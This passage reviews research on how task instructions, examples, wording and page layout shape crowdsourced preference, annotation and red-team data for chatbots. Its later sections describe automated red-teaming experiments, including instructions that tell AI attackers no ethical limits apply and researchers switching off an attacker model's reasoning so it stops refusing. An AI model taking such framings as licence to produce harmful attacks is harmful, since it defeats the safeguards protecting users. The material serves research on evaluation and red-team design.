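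*PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset of values from several countries, compares its data with Community Alignment and keeps only the prompts that people had written, because the invitation had asked for values. This is sensible, but it assumes that the invitation worked. PRISM partly supports that assumption, since the same wording shifted topics there. But one of the topics the wording encouraged was job search, where a typical prompt was "I can't find a job and I don't know what to do." A person can care deeply about that and still be asking for practical advice that most people would judge similarly.

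*PLURAL* also criticises PRISM for a lack of value diversity, citing Zhang and colleagues. Their finding concerned the chatbots' answers, not the participants or the topics. They took PRISM's opening prompts, had GPT-4o choose the answers that best expressed traditional values, and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on those choices. With PRISM's original answers, the trained model expressed traditional values better than the untrained one in 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. When they kept the prompts but used deliberately varied answers, the figure rose to 82%.

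### Effects on which answers people choose

Participants' backgrounds can also affect preference data if people prefer different answers to the same prompt. This effect is easy to confuse with the effect of background on which topics people raise. If Americans in PRISM rate a model poorly, they may dislike its answers, or they may have asked it about abortion more often than others did.

PRISM's model rankings show the effect of topics fairly clearly. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using 6,669 conversations from people who had completed equal numbers under each invitation. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in controversy conversations and poorly in open ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Refusals may be part of the reason. Answers that contained a typical refusal phrase scored about nine points lower out of 100 when other features of the text were equal, and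 contentious subjects give a cautious model more occasion to refuse. All these models are now obsolete, but Jung and colleagues found that rankings also changed by topic in LMArena votes from 2025.

The rankings also varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants from the United States, Llama 2 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Shifts of this size could be chance. Kirk and colleagues found that in random samples of 100 people, almost any of the top ten models could come first, and PRISM had only 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa. The comparison between invitations is more reliable because each invitation covers more than 2,000 conversations by the same people.

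PRISM's rankings also differed from those on Chatbot Arena. Among the 14 models that appeared in both, OpenAI's did much worse in PRISM and small open models did better. The choice of topics may partly explain this, since Arena's visitors asked more about coding and PRISM's participants asked more about politics and culture. But the people and their incentives also differed, and PRISM had instructed its models to keep answers to about 50 words.

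Comparing how different people rated the same answer to the same prompt can help separate taste from topic. In PRISM, at least two participants happened to rate the same prompt and answer in 40 cases. Their highest and lowest ratings were 35 points apart on average. When one person rated two identical answers, the gap averaged only six points, so inconsistent use of the slider explains little of the disagreement. But many of the 40 cases are greetings. Eight people rated the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. Few people hold strong values about that sentence, so much of the spread probably comes from how generously each person uses the scale.

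Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small panel choosing one model for everybody. They drew panels from PRISM's American participants, used each panel's average ratings to choose a model, and checked how other Americans in the data had rated it. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. A panel of 100 men usually served the population worse than a mixed panel of the same size. A panel of 100 White participants served the population well overall but left non-White participants worse off, which an average would have hidden. No model was the favourite in more than 45% of the conversations where it appeared. The simulation used existing models, so it doesn't show what training on each panel's choices would do.

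Studies that give everyone the same material avoid the problem of differing topics. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, had 262 people rate how offensive online comments were, with about nine ratings per comment. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports that the full dataset, which includes other tasks such as judging politeness, has 45,000 ratings from 1,484 people. On the five-point scale for offensiveness, Black participants' ratings were about 0.29 points higher than White participants' after accounting for the comment and the rater's age and gender. Women's and men's ratings did not differ significantly. In PRISM, women and men differed in what they wrote about, so the effect of background on ratings is a poor guide to its effect on topics, and vice versa.

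Pei and Jurgens used comments from the internet rather than from a chatbot. *DICES Dataset* (2023) applies a similar design to conversations with AI. Many people rate the safety of each conversation, and the published data keeps the spread of their ratings by gender, age and ethnic group instead of reducing it to a majority vote. Such a dataset is well suited to studying raters' choices, but it can't show what they would have asked, as PRISM can.

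Differences between countries can also be smaller than expected. Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, with three answers that expressed different values and one default answer from a Llama model. The researchers scored people's choices on two scales that explain much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. On these prompts, the scales did not explain differences between the countries, and people within each country varied widely.

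That null result leaves out a large difference between countries in how often participants picked the default answer. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The main analysis excluded those choices because the default usually expressed secular or self-expressive values and would have tilted the scores. Indians may have picked the default less often because of its values, or for some other reason, such as how it read in translation.

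Zhang and colleagues suspect that the countries looked alike because the prompts were about everyday, non-political matters, such as travel recommendations and help with writing. The World Values Survey, by contrast, includes questions about God, abortion and national pride. If they are right, the instructions that determine the topics also determine whether disagreement between countries can show up in the data. A developer who collected only prompts about recipes and travel plans might conclude that one assistant would suit everyone, because the data would include nothing on topics such as abortion, where countries might disagree.

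## Experiments on the wording of writing and judging tasks

PRISM participants chose when to use each invitation. Other researchers have assigned instructions at random, but mostly for language tasks much narrower than chatting with an assistant.

### Copying the examples

Task pages usually include a few examples, and workers tend to imitate them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for this instruction bias in 14 benchmarks for testing how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the questions from instructions that averaged about eight examples per task. Parmar and colleagues searched each set of examples for repeated sequences of words, merged similar ones and kept the most frequent. On average, this dominant pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and about 60% of the workers' questions.

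One of the benchmarks, MC-TACO, tests common sense about time. For questions about how long events last, workers saw three examples, such as one asking how long Jack played basketball. All three began with "how long", and so did 87.6% of the collected questions. Some of those questions would surely have begun that way without any examples, because few people say "for how much time" or "what is the duration of".

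The averages have the same weakness. In several benchmarks, the dominant pattern is "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", which is how many English questions begin. The people who wrote the examples were presumably trying to show typical questions, so examples and data would look alike even if no worker copied anything.

In a small experiment, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students in language technology to write five questions for each of two tasks, using instructions with and without examples. Ten students responded.

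| Task | Dominant pattern | Share with examples | Share without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking how long an event lasts | "How long" | 68% | 38% |
| Asking whom or what a phrase refers to | "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

The examples also reduced the number of different patterns the students used, from 10 to 4 for the first task and from 9 to 5 for the other.

This is better evidence of copying than the survey of benchmarks, but it also puts a limit on the effect, since more than half of the "how long" share remained without the examples. Ten people is a very small sample, and questions by the same person tend to resemble each other. Crowdworkers may also copy more than graduate students do, since copying is quick and they are often paid per task.

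Adding more examples doesn't necessarily help. The instructions for ClariQ, a benchmark of clarifying questions, had 18 examples, but the dominant pattern was still more common in the collected data than in the examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of varied questions and showing each worker a different random sample from it.

None of these experiments measured topics directly. The closest case is DROP, a benchmark of questions that involve numbers. Seven of the ten examples in its instructions asked how many field goals, years, yards, points or touchdowns there were, and so did 62.5% of the questions that workers wrote. But the researchers gave workers the passages to write about, and many described American football games, so the passages could explain the football questions.

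In a chat task, an example has both a subject and a wording. A worker who reads Anthropic's sample request about introducing a dog to a cat might copy its wording, ask something else about pets, or conclude that practical questions are welcome. Parmar and colleagues measured only whether workers copied wording. In DeepMind's Sparrow study, listing financial advice as an example of a forbidden subject did little to make participants raise it. The two results are compatible because Sparrow's participants saw a long list in which no item stood out, while MC-TACO's workers saw three almost identical questions.

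Copied patterns can also affect the models trained on the data. Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of the T5 model on only the questions that contained the dominant pattern. Across the six benchmarks they used for both sizes, the smaller model averaged 52.6 on new questions with the pattern and 44.0 on those without it. The larger model averaged 54.5 and 50.0. Training on all the questions narrowed the gaps to 5.2 and 1.4 points. Even the larger model had only 770 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how large the gaps would be in current systems.

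### Writing style and variety

An instruction can lead workers to include content that it never mentions. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) studied an existing set of short stories written on Mechanical Turk. Workers first wrote five-sentence stories on any subject. Other workers then read the first four sentences of a story and wrote two new endings, one that made sense and one that didn't.

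Schwartz and colleagues trained a simple program to identify which writing task a story ending came from, using the ending alone. It distinguished sensible new endings from wrong ones 64.5% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time, and original endings from wrong ones 75.6% of the time. The 64.5% result is more informative here because the same workers wrote both the sensible and the wrong endings, so differences between people can't explain it.

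The wrong endings contained fewer pronouns and more negative words, such as "hates", although the task only required that the endings not fit the story. Perhaps making a character unpleasant was the easiest way to write an ending that didn't fit a happy story.

These side effects spoiled the test that the stories were meant for. The test was supposed to measure whether a model could understand a story well enough to pick the right ending, but the program picked it 72.4% of the time without reading the story.

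In *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017) tried 13 versions of a task in which workers reworded sentences, and collected 200 paraphrases for each version. Workers saw which version they had only after accepting the task, so the version couldn't influence who signed up. The table shows the results of changing only the examples. The last column gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much the wording differs from the original sentence.

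| Examples on the task page | Paraphrases with the right meaning | Difference in wording |
|---|---|---|
| Two that changed both words and sentence structure | 74% | 68 |
| Two that changed only words | 90% | 55 |
| None | 84% | 63 |

Simple examples led workers to write paraphrases that stayed closer to the original. When workers saw another worker's paraphrase instead of the original sentence, the difference in wording rose to 74, but only 68% of the results kept the original meaning. A five-cent bonus for novel paraphrases had no measurable effect, so the examples and sentences workers saw apparently mattered more than the bonus.

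The samples were small enough for chance to affect the results. Jiang and colleagues attribute the ten-point advantage of no examples over the more complex examples to random variation in who took part. The advantage of the simple examples is larger and statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain.

Developers collecting chat prompts risk less by removing examples from their instructions than researchers collecting paraphrases do, because a paraphrase can be wrong, while almost any request to an assistant is a valid prompt. The main risk is that workers won't understand the task.

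### Tests with chat prompts

Researchers have recently begun to assign instructions at random to people who talk to chatbots, but mostly to answer other questions. In the largest of these experiments, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some could discuss anything, some received a new personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were grateful for, and others received a daily non-personal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

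The main results concern loneliness and emotional dependence, but the time people spent with the chatbot is also relevant to preference data. People who chose their own topics spent 6.0 minutes a day with it, compared with 5.1 for those given personal prompts and 4.9 for those given non-personal ones. If crowdworkers also lose interest sooner in subjects they didn't choose, conversations on assigned subjects will be shorter and so have less influence on training. The five-minute minimum makes it hard to tell how large this effect would be in a paid writing task.

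*Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 107 people with little experience of ChatGPT to one of three guides on writing prompts. All of them were learning about the dangers of social media, so the guides could change how they asked questions but had little room to change the topics.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), researchers told participants to use a study chatbot for any text-based question they would normally put to an AI model. Each person sent an average of 90 messages over about two weeks. The participants were students, and many of the topics were about coursework, academic careers and stress. The study had no group with a different instruction, but the result fits the idea that topics depend largely on who takes part when the instruction is open.

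No published study seems to have randomly assigned different instructions to people writing prompts for preference data and then counted the topics. Such a test would not need to be very large. If 5% of opening prompts concerned money under one instruction and 10% under another, about 430 people per instruction, each writing one prompt, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. PRISM had enough participants to compare three instructions this way.

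### Asking for people's own views or for a rule

Researchers have tested the wording of judging tasks more directly. Developers can ask workers for their own opinion of a text or to apply somebody else's rule to it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these approaches descriptive and prescriptive. The descriptive approach is useful for finding out how people's views differ, while the prescriptive approach is more useful to a company that wants a model to apply its policy consistently. Röttger and colleagues argue that many datasets do neither properly because their makers never decided which they wanted.

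They randomly divided 60 people into three groups and asked them to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Other guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

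The detailed guidelines increased agreement. People who were asked about "criteria" but given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal feelings, and members of both groups disagreed among themselves about much the same posts. People apparently relied on their own views when they didn't have enough guidance to apply a rule.

Auditors criticised Anthropic's 2022 dataset for leaving harm undefined. A one-sentence definition would probably have changed little, but several pages of guidance might have made workers much more consistent. High agreement would not show that the guidance was right, because people can agree perfectly while applying a bad rule.

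Detailed guidelines for judging could also affect topics when the workers who judge responses also write the prompts. To explain what counts as harmful, a developer has to name kinds of harm, and a worker who has just read about tax fraud may well ask about it. Röttger and colleagues supplied the posts that workers judged, so their experiment couldn't detect this effect.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, applies a similar distinction to preference data but bases it on why a developer should listen to workers. Workers may stand in for the developer, who lacks the time to judge every answer. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the model behaves, because they represent the people it will affect.

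Coyne suggests questions that fit each role. Workers acting as stand-ins could be asked "Which best fits company policy?", those providing evidence could be asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", and those with a say in the decision could be asked whether the system should be able to produce an answer. Somebody who isn't offended by a joke might still think that most people would be, and that a chatbot should be allowed to tell it. Coyne's case is philosophical and includes no experiment on how often the answers would differ.

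For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues told contributors to rank answers by how well they matched their "personal preferences, values, and interests". Low agreement in such data may accurately reflect how people differ. By contrast, people could contribute to the 2026 dataset of AI research reports only if they mostly agreed with the developer's reference choices. In Coyne's terms, such a test treats workers as stand-ins, and it may exclude people whose honest opinions are unusual.

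Anthropic's instructions were somewhere in between, leaving the meaning of "helpful" mostly to the workers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If they choose different answers, we can't tell from the data whether they have different values or read the question differently.

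### Changing the question before a choice

The most detailed experiments on comparison questions used a simple driving game instead of chatbot answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the game's scoring rules, showed them pairs of short paths and asked which was better. The vehicle loses one point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

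People can judge a path by the points it has collected or by how good its decisions were, and the two can conflict. In a hypothetical example, the destination is five squares away. Path A moves three squares away from it and picks up two coins, for a score of −1. Path B moves three squares towards it and picks up nothing, for a score of −3. Path B can still finish with 45 points, the best possible total, but Path A can finish with at most 41. The formula that reward models use to turn score differences into probabilities gives an 88% chance that people choose A if they judge by points so far, and a 98% chance that they choose B if they judge by how good the decisions were. Researchers who assume the wrong rule when training a reward model will misinterpret people's choices.

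Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other:

- **Extra information.** They displayed either the points or the cost of bad decisions beside each path, without telling people to use the numbers. In groups of about 40, both displays clearly shifted choices in the intended direction.
- **Training.** They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and had them practise. Both kinds of training worked in groups of ten. When people then judged paths in a different game, only training on points still had a clear effect, perhaps because the other calculation had tired them out.
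- **A different question.** They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per question, the shifts were small, and only the question about outcomes had a statistically significant effect.

In another version of the game, tunnels moved the vehicle to random places. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. Instead, the only significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions. Wording can evidently change choices in ways its author doesn't expect, so developers should test a new question before using it for a whole dataset.

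These results apply only partly to chat. Unlike the players, who knew exactly what was worth points, people comparing two chatbot answers have no agreed scoring system, which could make them more open to suggestion. But developers usually treat an answer as a single step, which removes most of the conflict between judging outcomes and judging decisions. That conflict may return as assistants carry out longer tasks.

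*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared two groups of people who rated real model answers. One group checked the answers for a list of errors and also gave an overall score, while the other gave only the overall score. The listed errors were more strongly linked to the first group's overall scores, and the paper concludes that the list had influenced how that group judged overall quality. But the second group hadn't seen the list and marked no errors, so their scores had to be compared with errors that others had marked. A person's score will usually fit the errors they marked themselves better than those marked by someone else, which may account for part of the difference.

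Many choices between chatbot answers may also reflect weak preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people on Prolific choose between pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset and sometimes explain their choice. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. People objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps.

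Some participants may have noticed the trick and kept quiet, since 40% showed some awareness of it. The answers also came from models of 2021–22 and were often poor, so participants may have had little reason to care which one won. Still, people wrote plausible explanations for choices they hadn't made, so requiring a written reason is a weak check on whether a preference is real. Wu didn't vary the question, but a different wording would probably affect close calls like these most.

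### The layout of the page

The arrangement of the questions can change the labels, even when the definitions and texts stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people on Prolific to one of five layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same kind of tutorial and could mark a tweet as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither.

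| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

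The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, since it needs the fewest clicks. With the same tweets and definitions, the choice of layout could raise the share of hate speech labels by a quarter, from 26.8% to 33.5%.

They then trained a separate BERT language model on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the single-screen model scored 0.77 on labels from all five layouts combined, and the other four scored 0.79 to 0.80, where guessing would score 0.5. These scores are close, but the models differed more in their individual decisions. On a scale like kappa's, the four multi-screen models agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90 and with the single-screen model at 0.68 to 0.75.

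A similar effect could occur in preference data if one developer asks about helpfulness and harm on the same page and another asks about them separately. Comparisons may be less sensitive than yes-or-no labels, because a general tendency to apply labels less often would affect both answers equally, but Kern and colleagues didn't test comparisons.

AI annotators are sensitive to the wording of instructions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that rearranging an instruction's clauses without changing its meaning shifted a model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

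The effect on a trained assistant may be smaller. *AIR* (2025) compares several judging instructions for an AI annotator and trains the same starting model on the resulting choices. The model's average score on a set of benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 42.7 with the best instruction, a basic one for scoring single answers. It rose to 40.7 with the worst of the four instructions in one comparison, which asked for explanations of choices between pairs. Even the worst instruction therefore produced most of the improvement. The prompts were identical throughout, so the two-point difference reflects how the annotator judged the answers, not what the prompts were about.

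## Experiments on red-team instructions

Red-team tasks supply part of the preference data used to train models to avoid harm, and developers also use them to test finished models. Researchers have studied the instructions for these tasks more closely than those for ordinary requests. In the largest experiment, an AI model acted as the red-teamer and worked from 45 versions of the instructions. An earlier project, STAR, gave human participants instructions that a program assembled from parts.

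### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming efforts, 38 of which relied on people and 190 on automated methods. They identified thirteen dimensions on which the instructions differed, then ran simulations that varied some of these dimensions.

| Dimension | Range in earlier work | In the simulations |
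|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | Any harmful behaviour, or one area such as medicine | Varied |
| Length | One line to several hundred words | Labelled afterwards |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete worked attacks | Labelled afterwards |
| Definitions of harm | None, one line, or detailed categories | Labelled afterwards |
| Expertise | No requirement, up to licensed professionals | Fixed |
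| Target system | Simple chatbots to deployed agents | Five models, same kind of access |
| Rules of conduct | Firm limits, or orders to ignore ethics | Came with the original text |
| Role | Writing prompts only, or also judging and reporting | Fixed |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no label afterwards, or a running score | Fixed |
| Format | Free text or a required template | Fixed |
| Limits | Thirty minutes to two weeks, or a cap on attempts | Fixed |
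| Timing | Together at an event, or separately | Fixed |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes or appeals to AI safety | Not applicable |

Two projects that look for the same harm in the same system can have instructions with almost nothing in common. Some projects publish their full instructions, but others withhold them to prevent misuse or never describe them, so readers often can't check for such differences.

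Red-team instructions usually give people a goal, some suggested topics and a list of things they must not do, whereas AI systems usually get a role to play and often an assurance that no ethical limits apply to them. Instructions for people are also more likely to concern one field, such as healthcare, because organisers can recruit people who know it.

### The simulation

Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real projects with human participants: Anthropic's open red-team task, Meta's Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a study of stereotypes in Korea by the university KAIST, a cybersecurity exercise by the company Gray Swan, and a competition involving the UK's AI Security Institute. They had a model rewrite each set of instructions to name a different harm while keeping its structure.

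The rewritten texts named harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm, each at three levels of detail. For psychological harm, the broad version named only that domain, the narrower version named self-harm, and the most specific version added an example of self-harm. Combining five texts, three domains and three levels gives 45 instructions.

A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each instruction. An automated procedure refined the prompts, and the researchers then tried them on five open models. This gave 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable replies. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

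| Feature of the instruction | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Broad, narrower or specific harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

All four features had statistically significant effects, but the design makes some of them hard to interpret.

The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the domain. For autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% with the broad instructions to 15.3% with the most specific ones, and for physical harm it fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7% as the instructions became more specific. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers a model's defences, while a narrow target in other areas leaves the attacker fewer ideas to try.

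However, the experiments covered only one narrower category and one specific example in each domain. Under autonomy, the narrower category was copyright and other intellectual property, which has little to do with controlling somebody's decisions. The drop may therefore come from the change of subject rather than the added detail. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing several categories at each level.

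The results for examples and definitions rest on five original texts. Only the Anthropic and UK texts had examples, and only the Meta and UK texts defined harm. Anything else that made the Anthropic text effective would therefore look like a benefit of examples. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and it became clearer when they repeated the experiment with a stronger, unnamed model as the attacker. The effects were in the same direction, but in the main statistical test neither examples (p = 0.08) nor definitions (p = 0.18) had a significant effect when the analysis allowed for other differences between the five texts. Both were significant without that allowance.

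Feffer and colleagues also compared these effects with the effect of changing the target model. A typical change in the domain of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. They conclude that the harm an exercise focuses on matters nearly as much as the model it tests.

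That conclusion depends heavily on which models were tested. Adding a well-defended frontier model as a sixth target increased the reported variation between targets so much that a typical change of target multiplied the odds by about 5.7. The instructions still had effects in the same directions, but the choice of model mattered far more.

### Simulated and human red-teamers

Feffer and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded but did not count their topics. The few initial prompts they print for each instruction give some idea of the topics. When the named harm was physical, prompts from the Anthropic text were about weapons, burglary and vandalism, while prompts from the Gray Swan text, which was originally written for cybersecurity professionals, were about access to roofs and electrical rooms. So wording left over from an instruction's original purpose can apparently influence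 the topic even when two instructions name the same harm.

The example topics in the reprinted Anthropic text include stereotypes about people from different cultures and the views of extremists. Discrimination and hate speech were the most common tags on the attacks in the 2022 dataset. The examples may have contributed to that, although they also included help with crime.

There are good reasons to doubt that crowdworkers would react to instructions as GLM-4.7-Flash did:

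- One model wrote all the attacks in the main experiment. It has no counterpart to the differences in background that influenced topics in PRISM, or to the roughly 50 people who wrote most of Anthropic's attacks.
- The model earned no pay and could not get bored or upset, so it had no reason to hurry or to avoid distressing subjects.
- It had safety training of its own. Feffer and colleagues had to switch off its reasoning mode when it wrote attacks, because it refused the task with reasoning on.
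- It sometimes lost track of the task. Its prompts included a request to explain climate change and another for a coffee shop's logo.

The safety training matters most for the result on definitions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger refusals. Crowdworkers have no such training, and a definition might well give them ideas. The result on examples is more likely to carry over to crowdworkers, because Parmar and colleagues found that people also imitate the examples they see.

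Simulated prompts may also be less realistic. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), a paper on attacks on image generators, describes human-written prompt sets as often small and culturally unbalanced, and machine-written sets as larger but lacking realistic nuance. Its solution is to have a model expand a varied set of human prompts. That could work for chat too, but the expanded set would start from the subjects the human writers thought of.

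Simulations are a cheap way to choose a few wordings to test on people. They can't predict what share of crowdworkers' prompts would concern fraud or self-harm. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants.

### Instructions assembled from parts

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, worked with people. They wanted to avoid a common problem with open red-team tasks, in which participants drift towards familiar harms or ones that are easy to produce. In January 2024, 225 people in the United States held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed company's chatbot. The instructions changed from one conversation to the next:

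1. The researchers divided the area they wanted to test into parts: the rules of a safety policy, three levels of how hard to push the chatbot, and several everyday uses, such as entertainment or looking something up. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, they added a list of demographic groups.
2. A program picked a value for each part at random and put it into a template.
3. The participant read the result and chose a topic that fitted it, or took a suggestion from a public list.
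4. They held the conversation and then marked whether the chatbot had broken the rule.

Assigning targets at random spreads the conversations because the assignment does not depend on what participants find interesting or easy. STAR's list had four racial groups, three gender groups and eight combinations of the two, or 15 targets. With 1,500 conversations, each target would receive about 100, usually between 80 and 120. If participants instead chose their own targets and only 1% picked a particular group, that group would get 15 conversations, and the researchers would need 10,000 in total to reach 100.

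Researchers can also use the same 1,500 conversations to answer several questions. About 500 would be at each level of pushing, so comparing the levels would require no extra conversations. But studying how each group fared at each level would divide the conversations into 45 combinations of about 33 each. Weidinger and colleagues also limited the instructions to five parts, because participants can keep only a few things in mind.

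In practice, the conversations were spread fairly evenly over the groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. The design relied on matching participants to the groups concerned, and Weidinger and colleagues had not been able to recruit enough people from those three. Instructions that assign targets evenly will still produce uneven data if there are too few matching participants.

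The even spread let them find a problem that an open task would probably have missed. The chatbot was not significantly more likely to produce stereotypes or hate about any one race or gender. But when they looked at combinations of race and gender, it was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men. This analysis was exploratory, but it would have been impossible with only a handful of conversations about each combination.

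### Comparison with earlier collections

Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR with Anthropic's red-team data, with conversations from a three-day public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, and with real conversations that users had flagged for bad chatbot behavior. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and sorted them all into 20 clusters. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

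| Source | Three largest clusters | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender and race bias (25%), racism (16%), medicine and wellness (14%) | 56% |
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts (21%), creative and sexual writing (16%), crime (15%) | 52% |
| DEF CON contest | Refusals and AI training (18%), personal and financial data (13%), account security and stories (12%) | 43% |
| Flagged by users | Advice and recommendations (30%), images and software (13%), refusals (11%) | 55% |

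STAR's largest clusters are the subjects that its instructions specified. Weidinger and colleagues also write that its conversations showed little clustering, judging by eye from a map of the data. The counts don't support this, since STAR's three largest clusters held a slightly larger share of the data than Anthropic's and a much larger share than the contest's. The counts are consistent with the weaker claim that STAR was about as concentrated as the open tasks, but on subjects that the researchers had chosen.

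STAR's coverage was thinner on subjects that its instructions didn't emphasise. Only seven of its 3,976 sampled conversations fell into the cluster on personal and financial data, compared with 122 for Anthropic and 494 for the DEF CON contest.

Advice and recommendations were the topic users flagged most often, but they were rare in all three red-team collections. They made up 30% of the flagged conversations and less than 1% of the red-team conversations (88 of 11,626). Users may have flagged advice that was merely useless, which red-teamers would have had no reason to look for. Even so, the result adds a little to the limited evidence that commissioned data contains too few requests for advice.

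The four sources differ in their participants, chatbots and dates as well as their instructions, and the clusters may partly reflect writing style. Weidinger and colleagues say that isolating the effect of the method would require a controlled experiment.

### Matching people to the groups concerned

STAR normally had members of a targeted group judge the conversations about that group, but it also collected some judgements from outsiders for comparison. Members decided that the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper's text gives 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%. The tables' figures are more plausible because the rate for each of the two rules was 40% or 41%.

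The difference was clear for hate speech, where members found a violation in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Members objected more often to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders were more inclined to excuse a reply with a disclaimer, but also to blame the chatbot for not challenging something the user had said.

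Matching participants to the group they targeted had no clear benefit. The researchers had expected people to know the stereotypes about their own group better and therefore write more realistic attacks. Participants who targeted their own group got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for those who targeted another group. These rates don't measure how realistic the attacks were, so matching might still improve the prompts.

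### Open and assigned targets

Researchers need to see a new harm only once to learn that it exists, but they need many examples to train a model on it or to estimate how often it occurs. This is the main reason to use both kinds of instruction. Suppose a harm would come up in one open conversation in 200. The chance that it appears at least once in 600 conversations is

$$1 - 0.995^{600} \approx 0.95,$$

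but on average it would appear only three times. If the researchers then put it on a list of 20 harms and assigned them equally, another 600 conversations would include about 30 on that subject.

Developers who rely only on a list may not notice what it leaves out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI developers' safety policies and includes a separate requirement to search for unknown risks. One policy scored 7% on this requirement. Its developer had promised to look for speculative risks, but only within categories it had already chosen, such as biased or disallowed outputs.

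Lists of risks also go out of date. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations carry out red-teaming, reports that teams who defend a system often see the list in advance and strengthen the system against the risks on it. Red-teamers who work through the same list will then find fewer problems. The system is better protected against the listed risks, but a low count is a poor guide to its remaining weaknesses.

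The choice of list can also affect later projects. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who work with red-team datasets, all with a background in computer science. Ten of them reused existing datasets and so worked within categories that somebody else had chosen. Nineteen dealt only with single exchanges, so harms that build up over a long conversation were unlikely to appear in their work.

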